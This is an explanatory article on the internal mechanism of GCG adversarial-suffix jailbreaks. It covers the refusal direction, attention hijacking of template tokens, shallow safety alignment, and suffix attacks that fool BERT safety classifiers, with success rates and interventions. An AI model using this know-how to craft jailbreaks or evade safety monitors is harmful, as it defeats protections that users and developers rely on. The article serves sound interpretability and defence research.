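# How adversarial suffixes and optimized jailbreak strings act inside a language model

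## Optimized attack strings and the parts of the model they act on

An adversarial suffix is a short string, found by automated search, that a user appends to a request so that a language model answers it instead of refusing. Developers train chat models to refuse requests for content such as weapon-making instructions and defamatory articles, and the models mostly do refuse when somebody asks plainly. When the right suffix follows the same request, the model often complies. The suffix usually consists of bits of words, code and punctuation in an order no person would write. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presented a search method that reliably produced such strings, which gave researchers a standard object for studying what happens inside the model when a suffix changes its answer.

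People were getting models past their safety training by hand well before that. An input that does this is called a jailbreak, and a hand-written one normally has a readable idea behind it. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, cite the well-known example of a user who claims that a grandmother used to explain bomb-making at bedtime. The story supplies an innocent pretext, so a reader can guess why it might work. An optimized suffix doesn't allow such a guess, but it is convenient for research because it follows the request without changing its wording. An experimenter can therefore hold either the request or the suffix fixed and vary the other. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) gives this separability as its reason for studying suffixes rather than other jailbreaks.

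The method of Zou and colleagues is called Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, and most of the suffixes that researchers have since taken apart come from it. Its objective is narrower than its effect. Write $q$ for the request, $s$ for the suffix and $y^\star$ for a compliant opening of $H$ tokens (a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, the unit in which a model handles text). The search looks for the suffix that makes this opening most probable:

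$$\max_{s}\; p(y^\star \mid q, s) \;=\; \max_{s}\; \prod_{i=1}^{H} p\left(y^\star_i \mid q,\, s,\, y^\star_{1:i-1}\right)$$

In each round, the method uses the model's gradients to estimate roughly which single-token replacements would raise the probability. It then tests a sample of those replacements by running the model, keeps the best one, and repeats the process.

The formula rewards an opening such as "Sure, here is" and has no term for refusal or harm, on the assumption that a model that has begun to comply will continue. Zou and colleagues had the opening restate the request because a string that changed the subject, by asking for a joke instead, would also make "Sure" a likely first word. A successful suffix has to prevent the refusal while leaving enough of the request intact for the model to answer it. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the model loses track of the request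 altogether.

### From the request to the first word of the reply

Before a chat model receives a request, software wraps the user's text in a template, a fixed set of tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. When the request has a suffix, the model processes the request, the suffix, the template tokens (which some papers call post-instruction tokens) and then its own reply, which it writes one token at a time. The template tokens are the same in every conversation, so any difference between two prompts in the model's internal state at those positions must come from the text before them.

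Almost all current chat models are decoder-only transformers, stacks of identical layers that turn a sequence of tokens into a probability for each possible next token. At each position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which begins as a learned code for the token and to which every layer adds its output. In the notation of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, layer $l$ updates the vector $x_i$ at position $i$ in two steps:

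$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

The first step in each layer is attention, which several attention heads carry out in parallel. Each head assigns a weight between 0 and 1 to every position it may draw on, multiplies the vectors at those positions by a learned matrix, and adds up the results in proportion to the weights. The second step, the MLP (a small feed-forward network), transforms the vector at each position separately. Only attention moves information between tokens, so any influence the suffix has on the reply must pass through attention.

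The subscript $1{:}i$ in the attention term represents the causal mask, which lets each position receive information only from itself and earlier positions. Since the suffix comes after the request, it can change the residual stream at its own positions and later ones, but not at the request's positions. The suffix tokens draw on the request, and the template tokens draw on both. The model uses the vector at the last template token to compute the probabilities for the first word of the reply, which determine whether the reply is more likely to begin with "Sure" or "I'm sorry". The model then adds the first word to the sequence and repeats the computation. Each new reply token can draw on the suffix directly and on the information the template tokens have already gathered.

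### The refusal direction

Somewhere along this route the model has to settle on refusing, and Arditi and colleagues found a surprisingly simple trace of it. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded the residual stream at the template tokens, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

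Here $t$ runs over the prompts. This gives one difference-in-means vector for each combination of layer and template position. The researchers chose as the refusal direction the vector with the strongest effect on refusal in a separate validation set, among those that changed the model's other behaviour little.

A difference between averages is weak evidence by itself, because harmful and harmless requests differ in many ways and any of them could contribute to it. The evidence for the refusal direction comes from two interventions. In the first, the researchers removed the component along the direction from the residual stream at every layer and position, then gave the models 100 harmful instructions that had not been used to select the direction. The models refused far less often and gave unsafe answers. In the second, the researchers added the vector at a single layer while the models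 processed 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse them. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused, saying that yoga could be dangerous. The same pattern held in 13 open chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

So the direction has a causal role in refusal, and in these models it works almost like a switch. It is less clear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues call their work an existence proof and allow that the direction might encode "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself. This distinction becomes important when a suffix is added to the prompt.

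In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) complicated the claim that refusal has only one direction. They computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts that a model might decline, including unsafe requests, requests beyond its abilities and requests with missing information. The directions differed, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 would mean the same direction, 0 a right angle). Yet pushing the model along any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in nearly the same proportion, and the choice of direction mostly affected how the model refused. A single direction can therefore still control how often the model refuses, even if the underlying mechanism has more parts.

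Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, found that removing one difference-in-means direction barely reduced refusals in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, which is harder to reconcile with the original result. The model answered 7% of harmful requests, compared with 65% for the similarly sized Qwen 2.5. Winninger emphasizes size, because the same method easily overcame refusal in smaller Qwen 3 models. But size can hardly be the full explanation, since Arditi and colleagues succeeded with one direction in models of 70 billion parameters and above. The long reasoning that Qwen 3 models write before answering may matter more. The evidence comes from a workshop paper mostly about one model family, so the question remains open. Still, the result means that in a recent model, lowering the activation along one direction may be only part of how a suffix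 affects refusal.

### How researchers measure a suffix's effect

Most findings about suffixes come from a handful of techniques, and they license different conclusions.

Attention knockout blocks the flow of information between chosen token positions. For example, a researcher can stop the template tokens from attending to the suffix tokens by setting the attention scores between them to minus infinity, which makes the corresponding weights zero. If the attack then fails, it depended on that connection.

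Activation patching runs the test in reverse. The researcher copies activations from a run in which the attack succeeds into a run in which it fails, without changing the failed prompt. If the model then complies, the copied activations were enough to produce the effect. Knockout and patching are both interventions, so they can support causal claims.

For a residual-stream vector $x$ and a direction $\hat{r}$ of length 1, the projection $\hat{r}^{\top}x$ measures how much of $x$ lies along $\hat{r}$. Dividing it by the length of $x$ gives the cosine similarity. Comparing projections onto the refusal direction with and without a suffix gives the suffix push, the distance by which the suffix moves the activation away from refusal. Because projection is only a measurement, it can't show whether a large push caused an attack to succeed or whether both resulted from something else.

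The dominance score, which Ben-Tov and colleagues adapted from earlier work on transformers, measures whose information reaches a given position. An attention layer's output there is a sum of contributions from individual tokens, so it is possible to ask what share a group of tokens supplies. If $Y$ is the whole output at the last template token and $Y_{\mathcal{T}}$ the part that comes from the group $\mathcal{T}$, the score is

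$$\hat{D}_{\mathcal{T}} = \frac{\langle Y_{\mathcal{T}},\, Y \rangle}{\lVert Y \rVert^2}$$

and the scores of all tokens together add up to 1. This differs from simply reading off attention weights. A token can receive a large weight and still contribute almost nothing, if the vector that the head takes from it is small or points the wrong way.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks an activation into parts a person might be able to name. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers label it by looking at the texts on which it becomes active. Joad and colleagues used such features to study what lies behind the single control for refusal. They found a core that many kinds of refusal share, along with more specialized features that go with particular styles of declining. The labels are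 interpretations, so researchers need to support them with interventions.

### How well the strings work

A suffix can generalize across requests or across models. It is universal if it works on many requests to the same model, and Ben-Tov and colleagues measure universality as the share of a large set of harmful requests on which the suffix succeeds. It transfers if it works on a model it was not optimized for. Understanding how one model handles different requests could explain universality, but it may not explain transfer, which depends on what separately trained models have in common.

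In 2023, Zou and colleagues optimized one suffix on 25 requests at once and tested it on 100 new ones. It succeeded on 98% of them with Vicuna-7B and 84% with Llama-2-7B-Chat, both open models. Strings optimized on open models also worked on closed ones. The often-repeated figure of about 87% for GPT-3.5 counts a request as answered if any of several strings succeeded, while the best single optimized string succeeded on 47%. With Claude 2, the success rate was about 2% even when any of several strings could count.

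Later measurements are mostly much lower, and they are hard to compare. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a judge counts as answered, and the judge may be a person, a trained classifier or another language model. Arditi and colleagues list a GCG success rate of 34.5% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests with its own classifier. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives rates of 3% for Llama-2, 80% for Vicuna and 4% for GPT-4 on JailbreakBench, another such set. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reports 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3, based on human labels.

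Part of this spread comes from differences between judges. In *What Counts as Attack Success?* the HarmBench classifier rated Llama-2 more vulnerable than Llama-3, while OpenAI's moderation filter rated Llama-3 more vulnerable on the same responses. The filter had flagged 34 Llama-3 replies that the human labels did not count as successes, and 32 were apparently refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. Another part comes from how successes are counted. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) criticizes an earlier comparison that gave a rival method 89% and GCG 31%. It objects that GCG was run in a single fixed configuration, since repeated sampling raises any attack's success rate when one success among many attempts is enough. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models (2025)* adds that checking only whether a reply opens compliantly, which is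 what GCG optimizes for, substantially overstates how often the model then gives a harmful answer.

Results on newer models are similar. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* reports that success falls with size across models of 0.5, 1 and 20 billion parameters, but the three come from different developers, so differences in training could equally explain the trend. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, tested a related attack, in which a string placed in an email or document that an AI agent retrieves steers the agent into an action its user never asked for. GCG succeeded in 24.1% of cases on Qwen3-4B, against 45.2% for a method in which a second language model writes readable injections. Strings from small open models did not transfer to GPT-5, a closed model released in 2025. Hofer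 and colleagues attribute the gap between the two methods to the instability of GCG's search under a reasonable computing budget. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) likewise calls current gradient-based attacks "still unreliable". A low success rate may therefore reflect a search that failed to find a working string, so it is weak evidence that none exists.

Researchers can study mechanisms even when success rates are modest, because they need only enough working strings to compare with failed ones. The choice of models is a bigger limitation. Methods such as knockout and patching require access to a model's weights, and most studies of what suffixes do internally use open models of 1 to 13 billion parameters. Ben-Tov and colleagues studied three models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues tested the refusal direction in models of up to 72 billion parameters, but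 they analyzed only one suffix on one model, Qwen 1.8B.

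## Which path carries the suffix's effect to the reply

Only attention can carry a suffix's influence to later tokens, since the MLPs handle each position separately. What arrives at a position is therefore a sum of contributions from the tokens that attention drew on, which Ben-Tov and colleagues use as the basis for their analysis. Leaving out a rescaling step that acts on each vector separately, the attention output at position $i$ in layer $l$ is

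$$\mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x^{(l)}_{1:i}\big) \;=\; \sum_{j \le i}\, \sum_{h} A^{(l,h)}_{i,j}\, W^{(l,h)}\, x^{(l)}_j$$

Here $A^{(l,h)}_{i,j}$ is the weight that attention head $h$ at position $i$ gives to position $j$, and $W^{(l,h)}$ is the head's learned matrix. Attention knockout removes chosen terms from this sum, such as those where $j$ is in the suffix.

The suffix can affect the reply through the template tokens, or directly when reply tokens attend to it. Its effect on the first word of the reply has to pass through the template tokens, but its effect on later words could take either route.

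### Cutting the connections one at a time

Ben-Tov and colleagues built a large set of attacks to find out which of these connections matter. They worked mainly with Gemma2-2B-it, a small chat model from Google. They ran the GCG search 300 times and kept both intermediate and final strings, which gave them 1,200 suffixes. Combining every suffix with each of 741 harmful instructions produced 889,200 prompts.

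The researchers kept the intermediate strings, so they had suffixes of very different strength, and they could measure the differences by testing every suffix on the same instructions. However, the 1,200 strings are not all independent, because GCG replaces one token at a time and strings from the same run can share much of their text.

In the knockout experiment, the researchers took 1,000 successful attacks, blocked attention between one pair of prompt segments at a time, and had the model answer again. They measured the flip rate, the share of these attacks that failed with the block. When the template tokens could no longer attend to the suffix, the flip rate was about 1, so nearly every attack failed. Blocking other paths only occasionally made an attack fail.

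The flip rate of 1 is mostly predictable from the architecture alone. If the block covers every layer, the template tokens can attend only to the request and one another, and the causal mask already keeps the suffix from changing the request's vectors. The vector at the last template token is then almost what it would have been without a suffix, apart from the effect of the extra distance between the request and the template. The model should therefore begin its reply as it would for the plain request, usually with a refusal.

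Most attacks still worked when the suffix could affect the reply only through the template tokens. These tokens must therefore usually take in enough of the suffix's effect before the reply begins, so the model doesn't usually need to draw on the suffix again for each new reply token.

### What a compliant opening cannot replace

Most suffixes seem to do more than make the model begin with "Sure, here is", even though GCG's search rewards only a compliant opening. The results above left open the possibility that the suffix only produces this opening, which then leads the model to give the rest of the answer. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this by supplying a compliant opening themselves, a technique called prefilling, and then blocking the path from the suffix to the template tokens as before. If the suffix only produced the opening, the block should no longer have mattered and the flip rate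 should have dropped towards zero, but it stayed above 0.6 for most suffixes.

With most suffixes, more than 60% of the attacks failed even though the reply had started with agreement. A reply that begins with "Sure" can still turn into a refusal or a harmless answer, and the suffix evidently helps to prevent that. It can do this through the template tokens, because the model keeps their vectors from every layer and can attend to them at each new word. Once the suffix has changed those vectors, they can influence the answer long after the opening.

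The same control roughly shows how much the opening achieves by itself. With most suffixes, fewer than 40% of the attacks still succeeded through the opening and whatever information the reply tokens could still get directly from the suffix. That is a substantial minority, so the simple account is partly right.

Ben-Tov and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the information that reaches the template tokens is also enough for an attack to succeed. They assembled 300 matched pairs, each with one attack that succeeded and one that failed. They copied only the attention layers' outputs at the template tokens from the successful run and inserted them at the same positions in the failed run. This made the model comply in most pairs.

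Patching also helps address a weakness of knockout. Cutting connections might make an attack fail simply by disrupting the model's computation, but disruption does not explain well why patching can make a failed attack work.

However, patching alone can't show how much of the effect comes from the suffix, because the copied outputs include everything that attention gathered at the template tokens. Some of the effect could come from the request or the template itself. The knockout results suggest that the suffix is the necessary source, and Ben-Tov and colleagues use the dominance score to measure its share.

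Together, the two experiments strongly suggest that the suffix affects the reply mainly through the template tokens, at least in Gemma2, which supplied most of the evidence. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* was later published in the peer-reviewed journal *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*. *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* provides independent causal support, since weakening the influence of heavily attended suffix tokens lowered attack success by up to 84%. Ben-Tov and colleagues did not study the MLPs, which could shape the signal before attention carries it from the suffix and after it reaches the template tokens.

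### Why the start of the reply is so sensitive

It may seem odd that changing a few formatting tokens just before the reply can undo a model's safety training. It becomes less odd once one looks at where in the reply that training has its effect. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared Llama-2 and Gemma chat models with their base models, the versions that had learned to predict text but had not yet gone through safety training. They used 330 harmful instructions, each paired with a harmful answer. At every position $k$ in the answer $y$ to a request $x$, they measured how far the two models' predictions for the next token differed:

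$$D_k = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\Big\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\Big)$$

Here, $\pi$ is a model's probabilities over next tokens, and $y_{<k}$ is the part of the answer that both models have already received. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. It was much larger over the first few tokens than later. Well into a harmful answer, the safety-trained model therefore predicted the next word much as the model without safety training did. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. "Shallow" refers to how many reply tokens the training affects, not to the model's early layers.

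A second experiment illustrates why such a small change can make a model look safe. On the same 330 instructions, the Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For the Gemma-7B base model, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Neither model had received safety training, but both had learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues. Safety training can therefore reduce harmful answers by making a model more likely to begin with a refusal. The finished chat models almost always begin that way. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases.

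A harmful opening also makes the rest of the reply more likely to be harmful. When Qi and colleagues started the chat models' replies with the first tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful replies rose quickly from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens. Fine-tuning a chat model on harmful examples can undo its safety training in very few steps, and it changes the model's predictions most at the first few tokens of the reply.

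Qi and colleagues attribute this to the training procedure. In supervised training, the model imitates replies written by people, who rarely write a reply that begins to help with something harmful and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, the model receives rewards for its own replies. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so training has few chances to penalize what would follow one.

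Two later papers develop this explanation in ways that could both be true of the same model. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) assumes that a base model tends to continue in the direction set by its first few tokens, whether that is refusal or compliance. Training can then shift only those tokens and rely on this existing tendency for the rest, and once that shortcut works, it doesn't need to go deeper. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) puts more weight on the learning signal, which concentrates on early positions and decays at later ones, leaving too little to change the later tokens much.

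GCG searches for a suffix that makes a compliant opening more likely, and shallow safety training mainly affects the opening of the reply. Qi and colleagues conclude that the attack succeeds by exploiting this weakness.

The prefilling control of Ben-Tov and colleagues fits this account less well. If safety training had no effect after the first few tokens, a compliant opening should have been enough, and blocking the suffix should have made little difference. The two findings are easier to reconcile because the experiments used different models and supplied different text. Qi and colleagues supplied the beginning of an actual harmful answer, which commits the model further with every token, while Ben-Tov and colleagues supplied an expression of willingness. Even after a harmful beginning, the models of Qi and colleagues did not always continue harmfully, so some resistance seems to remain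 after the opening. In most of the attacks that Ben-Tov and colleagues examined, the suffix had to overcome this resistance through the template tokens.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) gives another reason those tokens might be a good place to do it. The researchers took the template tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn and inserted them partway through replies. They used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations, to distinguish harmful from harmless content. The two were much easier to tell apart at the inserted tokens than at the reply's own tokens, and the difference became clearer as the reply grew longer. Inserting even a single token from the assistant header worked far better than inserting a line break.

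The model therefore seems to gather its assessment of the conversation at the tokens that open its turn, and a suffix acts partly through these tokens. However, a probe can show only that the information is present, and the inserted tokens are not exactly the template at the start of a reply. The overlap makes the route that Ben-Tov and colleagues found more plausible, but their interventions are better evidence for it.

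To test the role of shallow training, Qi and colleagues added training examples in which a reply begins harmfully and then returns to a refusal. The resulting models diverged more from the base model at later tokens and better resisted several attacks, including adversarial suffixes. This result supports a causal link between shallow training and vulnerability to suffix attacks, although additional training can change a model in other ways too.

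Two recent training methods also affect more than the first few tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared training in stages with standard direct preference optimization, which teaches a model from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression of the tokens of unsafe answers across three models rose from 3.3 with the standard method to 9.0 with staged training. The models also resisted prefilled openings better. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses the conversation and commits to a decision before it replies. The effect of training then spreads across the assessment and peaks near the decision, instead of clustering at the first tokens. A suffix would have to work differently on such a model, because the decision to comply would come before the compliant opening.

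*ShallowDefend* still describes shallow alignment as the normal condition of current models. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) draws a more cautious conclusion. Several studies have traced refusal to particular components in particular models, which suggests that some refusal behaviour is modular, but the survey points out that this does not show that safety as a whole is a filter added to an otherwise unchanged model. Similarly, the template tokens carry most of the suffix's effect in Gemma2, but not everything the model has learned about harm need be located there.

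### How the signal may form at the suffix

Knockout and patching identify the connection that carries the effect, but they do not show what happens at the suffix's own positions before attention reads from them. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, examined this earlier stage in a different kind of model, using four safety classifiers from the BERT family. A safety classifier labels a text safe or unsafe, and developers use these labels to screen what enters or leaves a chat model. A GCG string defeats a classifier by making it assign the wrong label.

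The researchers used activation patching and attribution patching, a faster gradient-based approximation of it. They found the same two stages in all four classifiers. A signal first forms in the early MLPs at the suffix positions, and attention then carries it to the rest of the text through the keys at those positions.

An attention head computes its weights by comparing a query vector from the position it is updating with a key vector from each position it could draw on. A closer match produces a larger weight. The head copies information from a separate vector, the value. An effect that travels through the keys therefore changes how strongly other tokens attend to the suffix. Ben-Tov and colleagues could not isolate this effect with their patching, because the attention outputs they copied had already combined weights and values.

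The study also identified neurons, individual units inside the MLPs, that the attacks used. Independent GCG runs converged on the same small set of neurons, and the researchers could interpret what these neurons responded to. They tested their interpretations by using them to construct readable adversarial texts, which also transferred to NemoGuard safety monitors about ten times larger. This is better evidence than a label that seems to fit, because a wrong interpretation would have been unlikely to produce texts that worked.

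The paper contrasts its MLP findings with earlier work that focused on attention, but the two are compatible. An MLP can prepare a signal at the suffix, but only attention can carry it to other tokens. Ben-Tov and colleagues may have found the later stage of a process whose beginning they did not examine.

It is unclear whether the same process occurs in chat models, because every token in a BERT-type classifier can attend to every other. A suffix can therefore change the vectors at the request's positions even though it comes after the request. The causal mask prevents this in a decoder-only chat model. A classifier also outputs a label instead of a reply, so it has no template tokens to carry the suffix's effect into a reply and no opening that could influence the words that follow. Experiments on classifiers therefore can't test either part of Ben-Tov and colleagues' account.

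They can suggest what to look for at the suffix. A chat model's MLPs also process the suffix tokens before later layers attend to them, so a similar signal could build up at the suffix positions. Patching the MLP outputs at those positions would test this.

There is less reason to expect the same neurons in a chat model, or even neurons that are as easy to interpret. *Shortcut Learning in Safety* (Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2025) found that current safety classifiers often rely too heavily on superficial cues, such as keywords that happened to accompany a label in the training data. Their performance dropped significantly when the distribution of keywords changed. GCG may repeatedly converge on the same few neurons because these classifiers rely on such simple cues. A chat model learns to refuse through different training, and its weaknesses may be harder to describe.

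### When the string comes before the request

A string can change the request's vectors in a chat model too, if it comes first. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) found that an optimized string's success rate depends on its position in the prompt, but neither the beginning nor the end was better in all five chat models they tested. They also measured attention from the tokens of the compliant opening to the string and to the request in successful attacks. Suffixes received more attention in the later layers, consistent with earlier work. When the string was at the beginning, attention in most layers was mainly on the request, and the string received more attention in the early layers than in the later ones.

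A string at the beginning can influence later tokens only through attention, so this result can't mean that attention is unnecessary. The string may instead affect the reply in two steps. The request tokens can attend to the string in the early layers, and the template and reply tokens can then attend to the altered request. In a measurement taken at the reply, that second step would appear as influence from the request.

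The measurement also uses average attention weights, which may not match how much a token contributes to the output. Eddoubi and colleagues recommend adding internal measures such as the refusal direction. Blocking the request tokens from attending to the string would test the extra step more directly. If the attack then failed, the path that Ben-Tov and colleagues traced would be specific to strings at the end of the prompt, and a string at the beginning would work largely by changing how the model processes the request.

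## How the suffix draws attention away from the request

An attention head's weights at each position add up to 1, so any weight the last template token gives to the suffix has to come from other tokens. Arditi and colleagues found that much of it comes from the request, at least in the heads that contribute most to refusal. They studied one adversarial suffix that worked well on Qwen 1.8B Chat, a small model from Alibaba. They ran the model on 128 harmful instructions that it normally refuses, giving it each instruction alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length.

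The researchers measured each head's direct contribution to the refusal signal by projecting its output onto the refusal direction $\hat{r}$. If $n$ is the position of the last template token, head $h$ in layer $l$ contributes

$$c^{(l,h)} = \hat{r}^{\top} \sum_{j \le n} A^{(l,h)}_{n,j}\, W^{(l,h)}\, x^{(l)}_j$$

where $A$ and $W$ are again the attention weights and the head's learned matrix.

The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction on harmful instructions normally attend to the request, which contains the harmful content. With the adversarial suffix in place, they shifted their attention to the suffix, and their contributions fell sharply. Any added text takes some attention away from the request, but a random suffix of the same length had no comparable effect, so the difference must come from the particular tokens in the adversarial suffix.

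This result comes from one suffix on one small model, and Arditi and colleagues don't present it as a full account of the mechanism. It also covers only direct contributions, though a head can affect refusal indirectly by changing what later layers receive.

The result also doesn't show why the contributions fell. The heads may have added less to the refusal signal only because they were receiving less of the request, which would shrink positive terms in the formula's sum. Or the suffix may have supplied something that itself works against refusal, which would add negative terms. Attention weights can't distinguish these possibilities, though they can show how common the shift in attention is.

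### Attention on the request in other models

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, measured the loss of attention in four larger models: Gemma2-9B, Llama3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They included every head instead of a chosen few. For each head they added up the weight that the last input token gives to the request $q$, and divided it by the weight the same request receives when it stands alone:

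$$\mathrm{AR}^{(l,h)} = \frac{\sum_{j \in q} A^{(l,h)}_{n,j}\ \text{(with the suffix)}}{\sum_{j \in q} A^{(l,h)}_{n,j}\ \text{(request alone)}}$$

At a rate of 1, the head gives the request as much weight as before. At 0.5 it gives half as much.

Hu and colleagues compared the rates at the beginning and end of GCG searches on 100 harmful requests. In Gemma2-9B, the median rate fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3. The starting value suggests that an unoptimized string reduces the request's weight in a typical head by roughly a fifth. The search then cut the remaining weight by more than 60%. The rate also dropped clearly in the other three models.

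GCG searches only for a suffix that makes the model begin its reply by complying, so the loss of attention to the request is a by-product. This loss appears in four models from different developers, so it is unlikely that Arditi and colleagues happened to pick an odd case.

Hu and colleagues also started with finished attacks and replaced some of the added tokens with a meaningless placeholder. The more of the original tokens they kept, the more often the attack succeeded and the less attention the request received. They saw the same trend with two other kinds of jailbreak, one that refines readable prompts and one that puts a series of example conversations before the request. The placeholders kept the text about as long as before, so added length can't explain the trend. But replacing tokens also damages anything else that makes the attack work, so attention to the request could recover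 when the model starts refusing again without causing the refusal.

The preprint overstates the loss of attention by calling it universal. When Eddoubi and colleagues placed optimized strings before the request, most layers still attended mainly to the request in successful attacks. The median rate is also a crude measure because it counts a head that normally gives the request 1% of its weight as much as one that gives it 90%, and many heads may have no part in refusal. The eight heads in Qwen are more informative because Arditi and colleagues chose them for their contribution to the refusal direction.

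### What attention weights leave out

An attention head multiplies each token's weight by a vector, so the weight alone doesn't determine how much the token contributes. Suppose a head gives 0.8 of its weight to the suffix and 0.2 to the request. If the suffix's vector has length 0.1 and the request's has length 2, the suffix contributes a vector of length 0.08 and the request one of length 0.4. The request contributes five times as much as the suffix, even though it gets a quarter as much weight.

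Two large contributions can also cancel each other out, whether they come from different tokens or from different heads.

The dominance score of Ben-Tov and colleagues accounts for both length and direction. For a group of tokens, such as the suffix, they add up the vectors that all the heads in a layer take from it. They then take the dot product of this sum with the layer's whole attention output and divide by the squared length of that output. The dot product is large when the group's contribution is long and points the same way as the whole output.

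In an invented two-dimensional example, the suffix contributes $(3, 0)$, the request $(-0.5, 1)$ and all other tokens $(0.5, 0)$. The total is $(3, 1)$, and its squared length is $3^2 + 1^2 = 10$.

| Tokens | Contribution | Dot product with the total | Dominance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | (3, 0) | 9 | 0.90 |
| Request | (−0.5, 1) | −0.5 | −0.05 |
| Other tokens | (0.5, 0) | 1.5 | 0.15 |
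| All tokens | (3, 1) | 10 | 1.00 |

The suffix contributes nine tenths of the output. The request's score is slightly negative because its contribution points slightly away from the total. A group's score can also exceed 1 if other groups contribute in the opposite direction.

The example also shows that the dominance score does not measure the suffix's effect on refusal. The request contributes a vector more than a third as long as the suffix's, and it supplies the whole of the second coordinate. If the refusal direction were $(0, 1)$, the request would add 1 to the refusal signal and the suffix would add nothing. If the refusal direction were $(-1, 0)$, the suffix would lower the refusal signal by 3. The suffix's dominance score would be 0.90 in both cases. Ben-Tov and colleagues acknowledge that they studied the size of the suffix's contribution and left its specific directions for later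 work.

### Comparing GCG with five other kinds of suffix

Almost any text at the end of a prompt might dominate the template tokens, simply because it comes last. To test whether GCG suffixes are unusual, Ben-Tov and colleagues combined 30 harmful instructions with six kinds of suffix, all roughly 20 tokens long:

- random characters or words
- an irrelevant piece of ordinary text, such as a historical fact
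- an instruction about style, such as a request to answer in capitals
- a forceful demand for a harmless opening, such as a greeting
- a forceful demand for agreement and cooperation, which works as a hand-written jailbreak
- GCG suffixes, of which they used 100

Ben-Tov and colleagues calculated the dominance scores in Gemma2-2B-it and averaged them over the upper half of the layers, where an initial comparison had shown the clearest difference. GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as the other kinds, and the request contributed much less when a GCG suffix followed it. The difference remained when they averaged over all layers. They call it hijacking when the suffix supplies most of what attention writes at the template tokens and the request supplies little.

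The comparison with the hand-written jailbreak is the most informative of the five. That jailbreak and GCG suffixes both aim at a compliant opening and both come right before the template, but GCG suffixes dominate the template tokens far more. Telling a model to agree is therefore not enough to cause strong hijacking. A jailbreak can also work without hijacking as strongly, so the mechanism may be particular to optimized strings.

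GCG suffixes also stood out when the researchers paired them with harmless instructions. A suffix can evidently dominate the template tokens without a harmful request. Its effect on attention comes largely from the string itself, as one would expect if the same string can work on many requests.

A layer-by-layer analysis of one request for bomb-making instructions shows roughly where this happens. With a GCG suffix, the request's contribution began to fade after about layer 7, and the suffix dominated after about layer 15. A failed suffix of repeated exclamation marks never dominated in this way. Because the request began to fade several layers before the suffix dominated, the change is more than a direct swap of one for the other within each layer. This layer-by-layer evidence comes from a single pair of prompts, though averages over 30 instructions agree with it.

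The model can still answer a request with a low dominance score, partly because the suffix tokens draw on the request and their vectors may contain a good deal of information about it. When the template tokens take that information from the suffix, it counts towards the suffix's score, because the score credits only the token from which attention takes a vector and not the earlier tokens that shaped that vector. A low score for the request therefore means only that the template tokens receive little from the request's own positions. The reply tokens can also attend to the request directly once the model has begun to write.

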